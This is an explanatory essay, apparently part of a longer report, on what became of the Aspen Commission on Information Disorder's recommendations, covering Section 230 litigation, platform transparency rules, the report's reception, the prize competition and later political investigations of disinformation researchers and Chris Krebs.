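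Some features are much easier to separate from content. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash said it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let them sue in 2021 because their complaint didn't depend on what anyone had posted. A rough test is whether the harm would remain if all the content were harmless. By that test, the co-chairs' second change is sound for many product features but doubtful for "watch next", the kind of feature that matters most for disinformation.

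### A hypothetical advertisement

Suppose a group calling itself Citizens for Easy Voting pays a platform to show an ad to Black voters in one city during the week before an election. The ad says they can vote by text message, and some of them send a text and stay home.

The FTC's repository would contain the ad, the name of the group, the number of times people saw it, and the targeting criteria. If the advertiser had chosen certain postal codes and an interest in gospel music rather than selecting Black users by race, a researcher would have to work out whom it was trying to reach. The repository wouldn't identify the people behind the group or show whether anyone believed the ad. It would also need to be updated quickly, because a correction is of little use after the polls close.

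Voters could sue the group under current law, since Section 230 does not protect the author of an ad. Federal prosecutors could act too, because Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law. The first change would let the voters also sue the platform without immediately losing on grounds of immunity. They might then obtain its records and learn whether anyone had reviewed the ad or ignored complaints about it.

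The voters would still have to find a law that applies. In 2023 a federal judge in New York held two men liable under civil rights laws for robocalls that tried to scare Black voters away from voting by mail. The calls threatened, for example, that the police would use voters' details to find people with old warrants. A case about false instructions without a threat would be harder to win. The voters would also have to prove that the platform acted with whatever knowledge, intent or carelessness the law requires, and that the ad caused them to lose their votes. The First Amendment would probably be less of an obstacle than usual, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote.

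The second change would matter if the group had asked only that the ad go to adults in the city, and the platform's system had shown it mostly to Black users. The voters could then challenge the delivery system, but they would need to show that it broke the law.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has been slow to act on research access. Senators published a first version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2021, a month after the Aspen report. The report may not have inspired the bill, and Farid Johnson traces its safe harbor to an earlier proposal by the Knight Institute. In March 2026 she was still asking Congress to pass a safe harbor. She also suggested limiting Section 230 protection to platforms that meet standards for transparency, privacy and users' ability to move to competitors. That would put pressure on platforms without making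 them liable for particular posts.

The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Services Act, which was still a draft when the co-chairs cited it, became law in 2022. The largest platforms must maintain public archives of their ads, let researchers study public data, and give approved researchers some private data under a detailed procedure that took effect in October 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for a defective ad archive and for obstructing researchers. Each platform keeps its own archive, so Europe doesn't have the single repository that the co-chairs wanted. Approved researchers must use the private data to study risks within the EU, so it is of limited use for learning what Black Americans see.

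American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when their algorithms recommend content. In 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled against the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered in Charleston. She had argued that Facebook's algorithm radicalized Roof. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims and that she had not plausibly shown that Facebook caused the murders, so she would probably have lost even without Section 230.

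In a similar case before New York's highest court, survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 shooting at a supermarket in a mainly Black part of Buffalo say that platforms radicalized the gunman by recommending racist content, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that two women have asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear their claim that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in the Rohingya genocide. Ninth Circuit judges Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson have written opinions that would deny immunity to algorithms tailored to each user. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court.

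Claimants have had more success challenging product design, mostly in cases about children. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not stop the state from suing Meta over features that the state says exploit young users' vulnerability to addiction, according to Mondaq's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. A month earlier, a jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman, as Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports. Meta later agreed to a $17.1 billion child-safety settlement with 29 states, which Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* describes as a benchmark for other cases.

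In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued. Under the opinion, in FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a company whose Section 230 defense fails early must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. That brings the law closer to what the co-chairs wanted, since more cases may reach the stage where companies hand over evidence. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, warn that websites will delete lawful posts to avoid the expense of litigation. The judges did not decide which features Section 230 covers, and the trial court had already ruled that the law barred some of the claims.

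Meta (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter in a case from Nevada, arguing that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect its decisions about how to publish users' posts.

The law has moved less on paid content, although that was the more modest of the two proposed changes. Crouch (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Section 230*, describes a case in which Amazon had so far used Section 230 to defeat claims that it knowingly promoted other sellers' misdescribed products. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users sue Meta over scam ads, but only on the claim that Meta had broken its promises to them.

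Congress has concentrated on protecting children. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported that a Senate committee unanimously approved bills in August 2026 that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The House had passed a version without that duty in June. Neither version would give adults a new legal claim over political or racial disinformation.

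## How the report was received, and what followed

The first press coverage, in November 2021, was mostly friendly. In *Information disorder ‘creates a chain reaction of harm’*, CNN's Brian Stelter called the report a good-faith effort and "not a partisan screed", noting that Donald Trump's name appears only in footnoted articles. The Washington Post's editorial board, in *America is sick with information disorder. Time for a cure*, approved of the co-chairs' starting point, that a free society will always have some misinformation. The Aspen Institute later told readers in an email that the Post had welcomed the report as a "cure", but the board had opened more modestly, writing that, according to the commission, the country isn't trying nearly hard enough to find a cure.

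Route Fifty's *Information Disorder Is Biggest Social Danger, Commission Warns* covered the launch webcast, where Robinson called free speech "a straw man in some ways", arguing that rules have always protected the public from harm. In the report, Robinson and the other co-chairs had been more careful and described free-speech advocates' concerns as legitimate.

Mathew Ingram's *What can we do about society's 'information disorder'?* (2021), in the Columbia Journalism Review, mostly summarized the report. Ingram disclosed that Newmark, who paid for the commission, sat on the magazine's board of overseers. Ingram thought the Public Restoration Fund was perhaps the most ambitious and controversial proposal. Congress would create an independent nonprofit to pay for education about misinformation and to support libraries, hospitals, schools and local news. The money could come from taxes, FTC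 fines, legal settlements or the technology companies.

The co-chairs also wanted someone to study how to compensate people harmed by misinformation, but Ingram found it unclear what that would look like. The co-chairs' precedents, which include the tobacco and opioid settlements, don't help much, because it is much harder to show that a particular falsehood harmed a particular person than to measure what cigarettes do to smokers.

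Joshua Benton was more critical in Nieman Lab's *How do you fix an “information disorder”?* (2021). He called the Commission's work "a solid report" and preferred its Section 230 proposals to anything in Congress, but he asked why a social media start-up should have to publish data on its most popular posts when Fox News and local newspapers would not. He found the trust-building proposals "airy", arguing that bringing Trump and Clinton voters together for lunch doesn't scale or attract the people who most need to come. He also suspected that a big federal program to secure elections would only harden the views of Republicans who thought the last election had been stolen.

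Much of this criticism is that people who distrust elites won't listen to a commission full of them. Shribman (2021), in *Drawing a bead on disinformation*, likewise called the study "sobering" and the group behind it "unmistakably elitist". The objection is strong against proposals that depend on public confidence, such as a White House strategy. It matters less for a public archive of ads, which would be just as useful whoever proposed it.

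Stelter and Route Fifty did not mention Noble, and Benton and Ingram only listed her as a member. Benton agreed with the co-chairs that people usually underestimate how much disinformation grows out of problems such as racism and inequality. He dismissed the workforce diversity proposal as a great idea that the last 284 commissions had also had.

A fuller discussion of race came from inside the commission, in Lin's December article. He praised the report for recognizing harm both to targets of "racialized or bigoted disinformation" and to rural and working-class white Americans, but he insisted that the two groups were not equivalent and thought they needed different remedies. He argued that the first group was struggling to have true accounts of its history acknowledged, while the second had come to believe falsehoods that seemed to explain its loss of status.

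### Criticism of the commissioners' politics

Conservatives criticized the commission before it made any recommendations. In July 2021, in the same week as the interim report, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a nonprofit newsroom linked to a conservative website, reviewed the commissioners' backgrounds and called most of them left-leaning. It also named seven of the 18 as showing no apparent liberal bias and described an eighth, Krebs, as openly Republican, so the majority was ten to eight by its count.

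The article's case against Noble rested mainly on her posts and talks. She had written on Twitter that technology was "racialized capitalism on steroids". In 2015 she had shared a link to a Marxist-Leninist website, and in June 2021 she had cited Angela Davis, whom the article called a Communist activist.

The link was to the autobiography of Harry Haywood, a Black Communist. Noble posted it three days after the Charleston murders, under a hashtag people were using to collect readings on the history of racism. She took from Davis the argument, which one can accept without being a Communist, that the dishwasher raised the standard of cleanliness everyone had to meet and so didn't free women from housework.

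The posts show that Noble has strong political views, which fit her scholarly doubts about companies that depend on advertising. But the co-chairs' proposals were much more limited. Platforms could keep selling ads, but would have to disclose them and might be held liable for them in court.

The Daily Caller News Foundation also reported that Prince Harry's Archewell Foundation funded Noble's center at UCLA, without giving an amount or a date. Archewell gave the center money in 2022, after the commission had finished, but it is less clear whether it had given any by July 2021. Readers should know when one commissioner's foundation supports another's research center, but it is hard to see which of the 15 recommendations such a gift could have influenced.

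Noble, Krebs and the Aspen Institute did not respond to the newsroom's questions. The Aspen Institute had already addressed the general charge in the interim report, writing that the commissioners expected people to view their work politically but "did not approach their priority-setting from partisan perspectives". Because an outsider can't check a claim about motives, it is more useful to ask whether the members' politics show in the recommendations.

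In its final report, the Aspen Institute proposed social and professional consequences for people who abuse the public's trust. It praised medical associations that wanted to discipline doctors for recommending unproven treatments, and The Philadelphia Inquirer for refusing to call Pennsylvania Republicans' review of the 2020 election an "audit". It also quoted a civil rights lawyer on the suspension of Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani. None of these examples involves a falsehood popular mainly on the left. This may only reflect what was happening in 2021, but a conservative reader could fairly ask who would face the consequences.

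The article also raised a problem for the proposal to penalize superspreaders. It quoted a June 2021 post in which Starbird complained that a "family conspiracy theorist" kept raising the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. Weeks earlier, Facebook had stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made. The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA have since judged a laboratory origin more likely, mostly with low confidence. Whatever the commissioners' politics, a platform that had followed the co-chairs' penalty scheme in 2020 might have suspended people for making a claim that is still unresolved.

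Couric gave critics another argument in October 2021, when she admitted in her memoir that she had left out part of what Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg told her in 2016 about athletes who knelt during the national anthem. A month later, the commission's report, which she co-wrote, called for higher professional standards in journalism. Her omission made her a poor advocate for that recommendation, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

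### "Big Disinfo"

Other critics doubted that disinformation was as powerful as the commission assumed. In *Bad News* (Harper's Magazine, 2021), the BuzzFeed reporter Joseph Bernstein used the name "Big Disinfo" for a new field of journalists, academics and policy researchers. He called the Aspen commission its "latest (and most creepily named) addition". He listed several commissioners, but not Noble.

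Bernstein argued that the field treats false information like cigarettes, as something that harms whoever consumes it. He attributed this idea to the advertising industry, which has always had a commercial reason to exaggerate how easily it can persuade people. Online ads, for example, often get clicks from customers who would have bought the product anyway. Facebook could not easily deny to Congress that its users were persuadable, because it had told advertisers that they were. Bernstein concluded that the platforms' critics were repeating the claims the platforms used to sell ads.

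Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation* endorsed the essay and repeated some of its evidence. In a study of Facebook users, more than 90 percent had never shared an article from a fake news site. Another study estimated that if one fake article was about as persuasive as one television campaign ad, the fake articles in its database would have changed vote shares in the 2016 election by only hundredths of a percentage point.

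The co-chairs do not seem to have answered Bernstein directly, but they quoted the Techdirt post. Its author, Mike Masnick, wrote that calling disinformation the problem, rather than a symptom of the underlying problem, "misses the point entirely". The co-chairs used the line twice to support their idea of disinformation as a symptom, so they took one of their main ideas, at least in part, from a defense of an essay that mocked their commission. Bernstein also discussed his argument with evelyn douek, one of the commission's technical advisors, on Lawfare's podcast *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, though she was not speaking for the commission.

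Bernstein wrote before the final report, and the co-chairs conceded a good deal to him by describing disinformation as permission. But they still blamed information disorder for worsening every other crisis, and many of their remedies would limit the supply of falsehoods. The transparency proposals are the least vulnerable to his criticism, because researchers need the platforms' data to find out whether he is right.

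### The $75,000 prize

On the day the report came out, the Aspen Tech Policy Hub opened a competition for projects that would carry out one or more of its recommendations. Newmark's philanthropic organization and ex/ante, an initiative of Schmidt Futures, paid for it. Four semi-finalist teams received $5,000 each to build prototypes. Krebs, Zamora and Roy then chose the winner.

The Aspen Institute announced in May 2022 that the $75,000 had gone to Alterea for *Agents of Influence*, a video game for middle and high school students. Players learn to recognize false claims as they protect a fictional school from a spy organization that manipulates its students with misinformation. According to the Aspen Institute's *Information Disorder Prize Competition*, the losing entries included Indiana University's public tool for detecting superspreaders and Ranking Digital Rights' model policies on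 online advertising.

The choice is a little surprising, because the commission had been wary of relying on lessons in spotting falsehoods, and the two losing entries targeted superspreaders and the ad business. A game was probably easier to finish, since it didn't need Congress or the platforms to cooperate. The Aspen Institute does not appear to have published any evaluation of whether the game worked, or a review of how the 15 recommendations have fared.

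### The request for a White House strategy

The co-chairs complained that federal agencies were duplicating work and reacting slowly because nobody was in charge. They asked the White House to set up a dedicated, apolitical team to define the problem, assign responsibilities to each agency, and look for gaps in the agencies' powers and skills. They wrote that they were not calling for new powers, although the team may well end up asking for them if it finds gaps. At the launch, Krebs said the government needed clarity of purpose and "not a 'Ministry of Truth'".

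Five months later, critics used that phrase against the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2022 the department announced a Disinformation Governance Board, led by the researcher Nina Jankowicz, to coordinate its own work on false claims about subjects such as migration and Russian interference. The department said the board would have no power over Americans' speech, but many Republicans did not believe it. The department suspended the board after three weeks, Jankowicz resigned, and the department abolished the board in August.

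The board was separate from the Aspen proposal. It belonged to one department rather than the White House, and the department's officials had suggested something similar in an internal memo in September 2021, two months before the report. Even so, its collapse suggests that Benton was right about how the public would receive a central strategy. The Biden White House published a research plan on "information integrity" in December 2022, but no overall strategy of the kind the co-chairs wanted.

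Trump reversed the policy on his first day back in office, in January 2025, when he signed an order against "federal censorship" in which he accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation to suppress speech. In April the State Department closed what remained of the Global Engagement Center, its office for countering foreign propaganda. The Federalist's *Trump’s Next Target In Dismantling The Censorship Complex Is CISA* (2025) welcomed the closure, complained that the center had censored The Federalist's site, and urged Congress to write the new policy into law so that a later president could not undo it.

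### Investigations of the researchers

The House Judiciary Committee began investigating disinformation researchers in 2023, after Republicans won control of the House. The investigation focused mainly on the Election Integrity Partnership, which had tracked false claims about the 2020 election and reported some of them to platforms. Stamos's Stanford Internet Observatory and Starbird's center at the University of Washington were two of its four partners, but Noble was not involved.

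Republicans on the committee accused the partnership of helping the government censor conservatives. The researchers replied that they had only flagged posts and that the platforms made their own decisions. By the partnership's count, platforms acted on about a third of the links it reported, mostly by adding a label. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that federal officials were responsible for the limits on their posts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had gone too far.

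The investigation was about work that came before the commission, but the same people had been prominent in both. Stanford FSI's *Aspen Digital's Commission on Information Disorder Releases Their Final Report* credited five Stanford researchers with guiding the commission, including Stamos and Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager. The co-chairs had also recommended that a federal team do work similar to the partnership's, joining with academics and election officials to "quickly identify emerging narratives".

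The observatory largely shut down in June 2024. Stamos had already stepped down as director, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract. The university denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work on child safety would continue, but the election research stopped. Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs, and the observatory's founding grants were running out, so the political pressure may not have been the only cause.

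The journalist Matt Taibbi attacked the commission in March 2023, on the day he testified to a House subcommittee. He called its August 2021 meeting the "Woodstock" of a "censorship-industrial complex" and wrote that its taxpayer-backed conclusions included total government access to platforms' data. Newmark, not the taxpayer, had paid for the commission, and the final report came out in November, not at the August meeting. The commission recommended giving qualified academic researchers some of the platforms' data, which is far short of total government access, although the co-chairs' inconsistent wording about who would qualify left room for the criticism.

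### The case against Krebs

On 9 April 2025 Trump signed the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, which accused "elitist leaders in Government" of unlawfully censoring speech. He revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered an investigation. Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025) reports that Krebs left his job at the security company SentinelOne a week later to fight the investigation. He also lost his membership in Global Entry, a program that speeds travelers through customs. A Homeland Security spokesperson told NBC News (*Former aide who refuted Trump's false 2020 election claims*) that Krebs was "under active investigation", but officials would not say why or which agencies were in charge.

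The accusations concern Krebs's time as head of the cybersecurity agency, when he contradicted Trump about the 2020 election, not his work for the Aspen Institute. In 2026 American Oversight's *Trump's Retaliation Against His Opponents* listed him among the people the Justice Department had investigated or indicted, without specifying which. By December 2026 there had apparently been no public report that Krebs had been charged or that the investigation had ended.

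The co-chairs had held up his former agency's Rumor Control website, which corrected false claims about the 2020 election, as a model for federal help to election officials. Mannix and Clark (2026), in *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections*, found that the Trump administration had drained the agency of staff and resources, and that some state authorities no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with it. A few months into the president's second term, political appointees asked the agency to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it, but the agency did not act on the request.
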